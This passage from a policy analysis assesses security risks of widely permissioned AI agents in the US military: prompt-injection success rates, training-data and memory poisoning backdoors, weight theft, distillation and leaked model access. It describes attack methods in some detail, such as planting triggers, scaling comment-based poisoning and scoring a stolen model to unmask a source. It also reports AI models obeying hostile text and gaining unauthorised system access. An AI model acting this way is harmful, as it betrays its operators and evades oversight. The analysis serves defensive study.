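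People were still better than programs at steering agents this way. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

These results don't measure how likely an attack is to fool a military agent. Some of the 12 defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to misuse the model. The researchers used ample computing power, and in the detector tests their program received the detector's confidence score after each try. A foreign intelligence service would rarely get such feedback from a military network. It could get something close by first practising on the public version of the same commercial model, although the Pentagon may add safeguards which that version lacks.

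### Success rates for recent models

The models have improved a great deal since then. The most detailed figures below come from the system cards Anthropic publishes with its models. VentureBeat, a technology news site, covered the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, and The Decoder reported on Claude Opus 5, which followed in the summer. Gray Swan, a security firm, ran several of the tests.

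| Model | Test | Attacker's success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, 200 attempts | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Gray Swan agent test, 1 attempt | 0.1% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
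| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan injection test, 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external test of indirect prompt injection, where the attack arrives in outside content. The tests differ too much to plot as a single trend, but failures have gone from frequent in the older model to rare in the newer ones.

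An agent's vulnerability depends on its setting as well as its model. Attacks on Opus 4.6 had a success rate of zero in a constrained coding environment, but the same model resisted them poorly in a graphical interface. An agency that reads only the best result in a system card could badly misjudge an agent it plans to use in a different setting.

Progress has not been steady either. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian laboratory Simula, found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection. The researchers complain that Anthropic disclosed this quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, and they found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

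The zero for browser agents is impressive, but it comes from only 129 scenarios. Even if each counts as an independent trial, zero successful attacks is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3 per cent. So the result does not show that Opus 5 has solved the problem for browser agents, though The Decoder's headline suggested it may have. A September revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. That warning was about alignment tests, but it also applies to injection.

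Anthropic's Opus 5 led the Gray Swan test, but the Pentagon can't easily use it, having ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from national security systems. GenAI.mil offers models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and there is less evidence that these resist hostile instructions. Agents mostly encounter such instructions through tools and outside content. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resists them well when they arrive directly in the chat but less well when they arrive through those other routes, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

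Nasr and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against Model Armor, Google's commercial filter, when it protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that is now well out of date. The researchers also list xAI among the developers that tested their models on a fixed set of known attacks.

### What happens after a thousand attempts

A low attack success rate protects an agent only if it rarely reads hostile text. Anthropic notes that every web page, embedded document and advertisement a browser agent loads could carry instructions. An adversary targeting a headquarters could make 1,000 attempts in a morning by emailing each of 500 officers twice.

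Suppose each hostile input succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and all n inputs fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1 per cent, the single-attempt figure for Mythos Preview, the attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success with 100 inputs, about 63 per cent with 1,000 and over 99 per cent with 5,000. Opus 5's rate of 2.0 per cent over 15 attempts implies a similar p, roughly 0.13 per cent per attempt, if the formula holds.

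The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so p stays the same throughout and the result of one attempt reveals nothing about the next. Anthropic's figures show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Starting from 17.8 per cent for one attempt, the formula predicts that attackers would reach 79 per cent against Opus 4.6 after eight attempts, but they needed 200. Mythos Preview also remained near zero after 100 attempts, where the formula gives 10 per cent. Persistence probably helps less than the formula implies because attacks succeed early in some scenarios and almost always fail in others. The 63 per cent figure is best read as an illustration of how risk grows with scale, and the real chance against a fixed set of attacks is probably lower.

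Dependence between agents' responses can also make a successful attack more damaging. If an attacker sends the same message to 1,000 agents running the same model, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of obeying, the attacker can expect one success on average, whether or not the agents respond independently. But if they all respond alike, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that none obeys and a 0.1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do. The agents on GenAI.mil share a handful of models, so a text that reliably fools one model could fool many agents at once.

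Attackers also learn as they go, which raises p. But an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, which gives the defender a chance to catch it early. David C advises organisations to log failed tool calls, which may reveal someone practising. The logs help only if staff read them and can shut an agent down before an attempt succeeds.

### Networks cut off from the internet

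Supporters of wide access can reasonably answer much of this by pointing to the isolation of classified networks. EchoLeak's last step was a request to an outside server, and no such request could leave SIPRNet (secret) or JWICS (top secret). An agent there may hold sensitive data and read hostile text, but it cannot send the data outside the network.

The reply doesn't apply to the agents that most Pentagon staff use today. GenAI.mil's commercial models handle unclassified work. NIPRNet, the unclassified network, connects to the internet through guarded gateways, and its users exchange email with suppliers, universities and foreign officials every day. An EchoLeak-style attack is at least possible there, so the safeguards would have to stop it.

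The separation of classified networks is much better at keeping data in than keeping text out. Intelligence agencies exist largely to collect what adversaries write, so a Chinese officer who suspects that the Americans read his email can include a paragraph meant for their AI agents. Captured documents, foreign news reports and social media posts also reach analysts with high clearances and, increasingly, their software.

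Staff also move manuals, spreadsheets and messages up from the unclassified network. The transfer points check each file's type and label and remove hidden content, which stops many conventional attacks. But an injection can be a plain, visible sentence in a correctly labeled file of a permitted type. A filter that looks for malicious code will not catch that sentence, though a reviewer who reads it may notice that it is odd.

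Getting secrets out is far harder. An injected agent could copy a secret paragraph into a draft, but the attacker would get it only if somebody later sent the draft to a lower-classification network, the transfer point missed the paragraph, and it ended up somewhere the attacker could read it. The Pentagon's AI classification pilot could make this easier if it leads to software assigning the labels that transfer points rely on, because an attacker could then try to inject the labelling system too. For now, large-scale theft from a classified network by prompt injection alone looks unlikely.

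A hostile note can also do harm when the agent has no way to send data out. If the depot agent worked on the secret network and could edit stock records, the note might lead it to record 400 brake pads that do not exist. The brigade would discover the error when its trucks needed the pads. An agent with broad write access could also falsify maintenance logs, personnel files or target lists. False entries that stay in a data store can mislead other agents long after the note is gone.

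An adversary can bias an agent's advice even if the agent has only read access. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to summarise 300 intercepted messages about a port, and one of them contains an instruction to treat reports of fuel deliveries as routine. The agent leaves the deliveries out, and the analyst tells her commander that the port is quiet. Narrower file permissions wouldn't help much, because the agent needs all 300 messages to do the job.

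In such a case, the attacker gets no answer from the agent and can't refine his text against the real system. He may never find out whether the attack worked unless he sees some change, such as a patrol aircraft that stops coming. This makes injection into classified networks less dependable than EchoLeak was in an office. The analyst would also struggle to notice the attack, because the summary reads well and contains no false statement. She could detect the omission only by going through the messages herself, which would use up the time the agent had saved her.

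## How can poisoned data turn broad access against its owner?

Unlike an injected instruction, which takes effect when an agent reads it, poisoned data can do its damage months later and need not contain an instruction. A false service interval in a parts catalogue looks like any other entry, so a filter that searches for commands will let it through. An attacker can plant such material in a model's training data, in the documents an agent retrieves, or in the memory it keeps between tasks.

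| Where the poison sits | Who could plant it | How long it lasts | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who publishes on the open web, or a contractor who prepares training examples | As long as the model is in use, unless later training removes it | Strange behaviour when a trigger appears, which ordinary tests rarely include |
| Agent memory | Anyone whose text the agent reads, including other agents | Until somebody deletes the note | A person reading the stored notes |
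| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can add to or edit a source the agent searches | Until somebody corrects the entry and every copy of it | Conflict with an independent source |

Narrow permissions limit what a poisoned model can reach, but they can't keep poisoned data out of its training set, which the vendor collected long before the Pentagon set up the agent.

### The 250-document study

Developers train commercial models largely on text from the public web, so a foreign intelligence service can contribute to the training data by publishing pages. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Researchers had previously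 assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be an impractical amount for a large model.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They usually used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text, and ran every setup three times, for 72 models in all.

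Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Engineers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor. The team chose gibberish, which is harmless, because they could measure it without training the models further.

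The backdoor worked in models of every size when the training text included 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

Finding a secret file and sending it to Beijing is a much more complicated behaviour than producing gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the study by Souly and colleagues does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour.

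Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. It adds that attackers have always found it harder to get any documents into a training set than to write more of them.

### From web comments to training data

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard it is to poison training data by posting comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of the pages in a large public web crawl. When they inserted poisoned comments into saved copies of such pages, 71.9 per cent survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters that developers use to remove junk. Multiplying the three rates suggests that about 0.13 per cent of the pages an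 attacker tries would yield a poisoned training document. To get 250 such documents into the training set, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting.

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can poison them by buying expired domains on the list and replacing their content. This can cost as little as $60, according to the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance written with other American and allied agencies.

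Clean post-training can remove much of the bias that poisoned data introduces into a model. Graf and colleagues trained small models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, in pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. After clean post-training, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40 per cent of the bias, while a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15 per cent.

### A backdoor that runs commands

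The closest evidence on agents comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), which trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. It then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can change the attack at any time by rewriting the script, without touching the model again.

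The most effective poisoned documents were ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a routine software fix, and stated that a certain trigger calls for the command. One trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to insert into the agent's input. Another was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might well appear on a machine at the targeted company without the attacker doing anything.

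The largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of prompts when the trigger was the file path, and on 10.5 per cent when it was the rare characters. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued it. They also scored as well as clean models on tests of ability, so a buyer who ran only those tests would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor grew stronger with model size, from 13.1 per cent in their smallest model, whereas the bias in Graf and colleagues' models faded with size. The two teams planted very different things, a fixed command and a mild preference respectively, and neither trained a model close to commercial size, so nobody can yet say with confidence which trend holds in commercial models.

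Findings also conflict on whether post-training disables backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor that had made models answer harmful requests. The same kind of training barely affected Hu and colleagues' backdoor. One likely reason is that preference data contains many examples of refusing harmful requests but few involving shell commands.

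Reaching 92.7 per cent also required about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500, the rare-character trigger still worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run, and Hu and colleagues did not test the file-path trigger at that level. At Graf and colleagues' rate of inclusion, an attacker would need to comment on roughly 1.9 million pages to place 2,500 documents and 385 million to place 500,000. These estimates are crude because the documents differed, but they suggest that a reliable backdoor of this kind would take a large campaign.

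The harm then depends on what the agent can access. An agent on SIPRNet could not reach the attacker's server, but one on the unclassified network might download and run the script if it had permission to run programs. Hu and colleagues consider least privilege, isolation and human approval of risky commands more practical than trying to guarantee clean data.

### False memories

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested whether an outsider could plant a false note in an agent's memory. They hid a reusable instruction in realistic documents, including legal filings and code, and checked whether the agent saved it to memory. Then they started a new session without the document and checked whether the agent retrieved the note and acted on it. One example was a note that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular outside address.

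The figures below are for notes meant to change an agent's actions, with the model itself deciding what to save.

| Model | Saved the false note | Acted on it in a related task, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 60% |

An attack has to succeed at every stage. When a separate program managed the memory, between 3 and 66 per cent of attacks worked from start to finish on related tasks, depending on the model, and at most 5 per cent did on unrelated ones. Claude had a low rate of saving notes but was still vulnerable. When the researchers manually tried attacks that had already succeeded on the public web version of Claude, 24 of 25 planted the note, the same as for ChatGPT.

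A carefully optimised warning in the system prompt cut the rate at which GPT-5.5 saved false notes from 91.5 to 2.0 per cent. When attackers adapted to the warning, the rate rose to 7.0 per cent for GPT-5.5 and from 2.5 to 37.5 per cent for Kimi K2.6.

Some older figures deserve more suspicion. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier attack with a reported injection rate above 95 per cent had been tested mostly in idealised settings.

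A single delivery note could lead the depot agent to record something false, such as that the supply officer wants stock reports copied to the supplier. When she asked for a stock report three months later, the agent would email a copy to the supplier. If she had deleted the delivery note by then, she couldn't find the cause by searching her inbox. The false record would do little harm if the agent had no permission to send email.

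An agent that works in a team can also receive poisoned data from other agents. In tests of ten agents for *MemPoison* (2026), poisoned memories changed 55 to 67 per cent of responses when there was no defence, and entries that arrived through tools or other agents did more harm than those from users. Cleaning the memory cut the rate to 27 per cent. Designers could also make agents save and retrieve less, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that the settings that expose memory to poisoning also improve performance on long tasks.

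### A false entry in the parts catalogue

An attacker can change an agent's answer by corrupting a small part of the collection it searches, as long as the planted entries rank near the top for the targeted question. The 2026 survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an experiment in which five planted documents per question produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 90 per cent of the time.

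An agent with broader access reads data that more people can edit. Suppose each catalogue has a 1 per cent chance of containing a planted entry that bears on the depot agent's work. If the chances are independent, an agent that searches 40 catalogues has a 33 per cent chance of encountering at least one such entry. The data catalogues that Hegseth ordered in January 2026 would make such an agent much easier to build.

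Suppose a supplier with a valid account changes one number in a parts catalogue, so that trucks appear to need new brake pads every 24,000 miles instead of every 12,000. The brigade has 300 trucks, and each drives 1,000 miles a month, so it needs 25 sets of pads a month, or 150 over six months. The depot agent reads the false interval and orders only 75 for that period.

If the agent can only draft an order, the damage is a shortage of 75 sets, which the officer might catch because she ordered 150 last time. An agent that can also edit other records might change the maintenance schedule to match the catalogue. A scheduling agent would then cancel half the brake inspections, and a third agent, which reports on readiness, would count the uninspected trucks as fit to drive. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of this kind of cascade, in which one compromised agent spreads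 false information to others that rely on it.

Correcting the catalogue would no longer fix the problem. Someone would also have to find every record that an agent had changed because of the catalogue error. Comparing the schedule, order history and readiness report would not reveal the mistakes, because all three would match.

### When more sources help

Supporters of wide access reasonably reply that an agent with more sources can check them against each other. An agent confined to the parts catalogue is easier to fool here, because it cannot detect that 24,000 miles is wrong. One that can also read workshop logs would find that mechanics were replacing worn pads at around 12,000 miles, and could flag the conflict before anyone placed an order.

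The benefit can be large if the sources are independent. Suppose each of three sources has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and the agent believes the majority. Two or more must be wrong for the agent to err, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 per cent

If two of the sources copy the third, all three are right or wrong together, and the chance of error stays at 5 per cent. Adding more copies would make the agent more confident without making it more accurate. Sources also stop being independent when one contractor has permission to edit them all.

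Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, tested what happens when an attacker fakes agreement. For each question, they planted three differently worded passages supporting the same false answer, and the model answered from the five highest-ranked passages. All three planted passages made the top five in 53 per cent of cases. With two published defences that look for agreement among passages, the attacker's answer won 23 per cent of the time when one of the five passages was planted, 52 per cent with two and 59 per cent with three.

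The defences also reduced accuracy on clean questions from 33 to 22 per cent. Li and colleagues built a detector that removes suspiciously similar groups of passages. Its strictest setting cut the attacker's overall success from 58 to 17 per cent, but clean accuracy fell to 19 per cent because honest sources on the same subject also resemble one another. They used small models and placed the planted passages directly among the candidates for retrieval, so the exact rates may not carry over to a military system. A military agent would probably still face the same difficulty, because an agent that sees only the text of five passages can't tell whether five people wrote them.

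In the brake-pad case, read access to the workshop logs helps expose the false interval, but permission to edit the schedule helps hide it because the agent turns one bad entry into several that seem to confirm it. A designer could therefore let an agent read widely but restrict what it writes, and keep its output out of the records that other agents use as evidence. A hijacked agent with wide read access could still leak more data than one with narrow access.

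### Tracking origin, signing data and checking integrity

In May 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners recommend that organisations record where each piece of data came from and what has happened to it since, in a signed ledger that users can add to but not alter. They also advise organisations to compute a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Under the guidance, whoever revises the data should digitally sign the new version.

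These measures work well against an intruder who changes a file in storage or in transit, because the hash no longer matches. They would not stop the supplier, who has a valid account and can sign his false interval. The NSA acknowledges a similar limit of content credentials, which are signed labels that show a file's origin and edits. It says such a label can't by itself establish that the content is true.

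The ledger is more useful for cross-checking. It would show that the new maintenance schedule and the smaller order came from the same catalogue entry, so an agent or an auditor could count them as one source. For uncurated web data, the NSA suggests trusting a claim only if it appears on many sites, so that an attacker has to poison more of them. It also recommends removing duplicates and near-duplicates, though mainly to improve a model's performance. Removing them would catch plain copies, but perhaps not the reworded passages that Li and colleagues planted.

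The Pentagon did not train the commercial models on GenAI.mil, so it has to rely on the vendors for the training data. The NSA advises buyers to consider requiring formal certification that a model is free from known compromised data. A vendor could honestly sign that certification without having found 250 poisoned documents in the training data.

The later guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners applies similar ideas to agents. The agencies want agents to show where the key parts of an answer came from, and logs to record what each agent retrieved. They also recommend separate roles for agents that read and agents that act. Staff should confirm critical facts against multiple sources, and redundant agents can check each other's work, although this check is weak if they all read the same parts catalogue.

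A log of sources matters most when the damage is hard to see. In Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, Steve Tidwell, a threat manager in the aerospace and defence industry, imagines a poisoned supplier file that leads an agent to cool titanium at the wrong rate. The metal passes inspection but fails under stress in flight. Tidwell offers no evidence that anyone has done this, but he sensibly demands that the log record whether the agent relied on verified physical data or an unverified supplier update. Investigators could then trace other parts made using the same update before they failed.

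## What does an adversary gain by stealing a military model?

An adversary who copies a military model can run it on their own computers for years, and no American log will record what they ask it. Injected text and poisoned data, by contrast, help an adversary only while the Pentagon keeps using the affected agent. What an adversary gains from theft depends on which of four things they take.

| What the thief takes | What he needs | What he gets | What he still lacks |
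|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Access to a very large file and a way to move it | The whole model, to run, retrain or question without limits | The agent's tools and live data |
| Behaviour, through distillation | Many thousands of the model's answers | A model of his own that imitates the original on chosen subjects | The original's other abilities |
| Instructions and tool list | A few pages of text | The agent's task, rules and connections | The model |
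| Use of a restricted model | A working login or key | Answers, until somebody closes the account | A copy to keep |

### Stolen weights

Training a model costs far more than running it, so an adversary that steals the weights avoids most of the expense. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two models that are now obsolete, while generating a thousand tokens with a finished model cost less than half a cent.

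An adversary who steals the model also escapes the limits its owner enforces from outside the model, such as account bans and filters on answers. He can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and a military version might need little retraining. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

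The best use of stolen weights for a foreign military may be to rehearse attacks. With an exact copy of the Pentagon's model, an attacker can test a million versions of a hostile delivery note on its own computers, compute the probability that each will trigger the tool call it wants, and send only the best one. The automated attacks by Nasr and colleagues relied on scores broadly similar to these probabilities.

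A model's size is the main obstacle to stealing it. RAND assumed that a frontier model takes up terabytes, which makes copying it easier to notice and prevent. If engineers limit a storage server's outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, moving one terabyte (8 trillion bits) would take about 93 days. A 20-kilobyte file, enough for a long set of agent instructions, would take under a second.

Some military models fall between these extremes. Defense One (2026) reported on startups that adapt open-source models for classified settings. Developers often do this by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original model unchanged. Because the original model is public, a thief needs to steal only the extra weights. A 200-megabyte set would take about 27 minutes to transfer under the same limit.

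### RAND's routes and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Many are ordinary hacking methods, such as using stolen passwords or exploiting unpatched software. Others include bribing staff, compromising a supplier and breaking in with weapons. RAND noted that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. It found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 methods, though usually to steal something other than a model.

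It then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations |

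Each of RAND's security levels includes the measures of the levels below it. At level 3, authorised staff can use the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult. Level 4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. RAND put least privilege at level 1, which is meant to stop amateurs. A system that holds weights would fail level 1 if its agents inherited their users' full access.

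In 2026 the leading AI companies were at roughly level 3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay published after the release of Claude Mythos Preview. That is below what they would need to defend against Chinese state hackers. The essay notes that Anthropic has adopted some measures close to level 4, such as allowing only approved programs to run.

In October 2026, Anthropic's safety roadmap set July 2027 as the target for a major hardening of the company's internal systems. In May the company had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of its key workflows under extreme security and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It still says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies'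 safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits, which makes such plans hard for outsiders to check.

### How agents and extra copies add routes

Most over-permissioned agents cannot leak the weights of the model that runs them. The depot agent's host program sends text to a server and gets text back, and the supply officer's 200,000 files do not include the model.

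Agents that maintain computer systems are more dangerous. An agent that installs each new model on a group of military servers may be able to read the stored weights, use the keys that decrypt them and change the deployment software. An attacker who plants an instruction in a bug report could get the agent to copy the weights or, far more easily, send out a key.

A designer can close much of this route by having a separate service install the model at the agent's request, so that the agent never has access to the file or the keys. Someone still has to configure that service correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a configuration error in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet.

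Rapid fielding also puts copies of a model in more places, and RAND counts less secure extra copies as a separate route to theft. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September 2026 that the department used to rely on a single model. By then it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other vendors', according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael's reason was sensible, since any one vendor may fall behind. But every additional model needs servers, keys and people to maintain it, and the 30-day target for new releases means repeating the work often. If ten sites each had an independent 2 per cent chance of losing a copy in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18 per cent.

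Some copies of a military model will be close to the enemy. Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that military AI must increasingly run on ships, aircraft and forward bases that may lose contact with a data centre. An adversary could capture a computer that holds one of these copies. Encryption would protect the model's weights if the computer was off, but perhaps not if it was running.

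A copy of a general commercial model on SIPRNet may be safer than the vendor's own copy. But a thief who wants the model will look for the least protected copy anywhere, so the Pentagon's precautions can't protect it from theft any better than the vendor does.

### The distillation campaigns of February 2026

An adversary can distill a model without breaking in, because training the copy requires only the model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

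| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced step-by-step training examples. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

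Anthropic says it identified each laboratory "with high confidence" from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. However, it published none of the underlying records, it competes with all three laboratories, and it cited the episode in support of chip export controls, which it already favored.

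Whether this counts as theft is a separate dispute. The Fortune editor Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely apply to their own models, so the false accounts are easier to condemn than the technique.

Distilling a military model through one stolen GenAI.mil login would be slow. An official told Vincent that the platform had no API access, so a program could not send it questions automatically. At 200 typed questions a day, a thief would need more than two years to match DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges. The thief would do better to distil the commercial version, which probably has most of the same abilities. It would lack whatever the Pentagon had added, but a few hundred well-chosen questions to the military version might reveal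 the additions the thief wanted.

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies because of its skill at finding software flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to it on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

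The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises Anthropic's later account of what appears to be the same incident. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a string of characters that identifies an authorised program. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos was reachable through it for about two of them. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

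Two weeks of use could still be valuable to a state. Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems during a government test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). A Chinese team would not have had the testers' access to those systems, but it could have searched commercial software that the US military also runs. It would have kept the list of flaws after Anthropic cancelled the key.

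David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a Discord group had got in, China must have done so already, but he offered no evidence. His stronger argument was that a leak was nearly inevitable because, by his estimate, thousands of people at the 40 companies had access. Access rules are also uneven because the laboratories set them ad hoc for different customers, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI.

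An over-permissioned agent adds to this risk if it can read files where programmers have left keys. An attacker who tricks the agent into revealing a key only has to get one line of text out.

### Stolen instructions and tool lists

An attacker may get an agent's standing instructions and tool list by prompting the agent to repeat them, or by finding them in a log or on a developer's laptop.

Suppose a planning agent has instructions to prioritise fuel for two named ports over all other shipments from 1 March, and has a tool that reserves tanker aircraft. A Chinese officer who reads the instructions and tool list learns, without running the model, where and roughly when the Americans expect to operate. If the instructions also tell the agent to report only stock discrepancies above 5 per cent, a corrupt supplier who knows the threshold can steal 4 per cent without the agent reporting it.

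The tool list also makes prompt injection easier. An attacker who knows the email tool's exact name and the inputs it expects can write a hostile note that fits the agent's normal work.

AI laboratories have a similar problem with their research techniques. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains that a valuable technique can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen, whereas a laboratory can keep its weights on a few guarded servers. The study lists 44 such routes. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know all of it.

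The Pentagon could do the same with agents by keeping operational details out of standing instructions and supplying each detail only for the task that needs it. Stealing one agent's text would then expose only one task. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the strictest versions of this approach restrict daily work more than guarding weights does, because they affect ordinary documents and conversations.

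### Models trained on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train models on classified data. The companies would train copies of their models in a secure data centre approved for classified projects, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Engadget notes that such models could give more accurate and detailed answers about situations that resemble secret past events. By contrast, the Pentagon's unclassified version of ChatGPT keeps users' data inside its own environment, and OpenAI does not train on that data, Fortune (2026) reported.

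When an agent looks up a secret document, the document stays in a file, so the system can check whether the user may open it, and an officer can later correct or delete it. Training a model on the document spreads its contents across billions of weights that carry no classification labels. Language models can memorise passages from their training data, especially those that occur many times, and repeat them word for word.

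A model trained on data from several compartments can reveal a secret from one to a user cleared only for another. A logistics planner might ask why a certain port is unreliable and receive a detail from a spy's report that she isn't cleared to read. This could happen even if she wasn't seeking the detail, and the file permissions on the original report would not prevent it.

The Pentagon could require every user to hold clearances for everything in the training data, but then few people could use the model. Or it could train a separate model for each compartment to keep the secrets apart, but then each model would lose the benefit of combining them, and the Pentagon would have more models to guard.

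A thief with the weights can search for secrets more thoroughly than any user. Suppose Chinese counterintelligence suspects that one of 400 shipyard workers is an American source. It writes a sentence in the style of an intelligence report, with a blank for the source's name, and calculates how likely the stolen model is to fill the blank with each worker's name. Common names will score well for innocent reasons, so it runs the same test on the original model, from before the secret training, and subtracts:

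score = log P(name | stolen model) − log P(name | original model)

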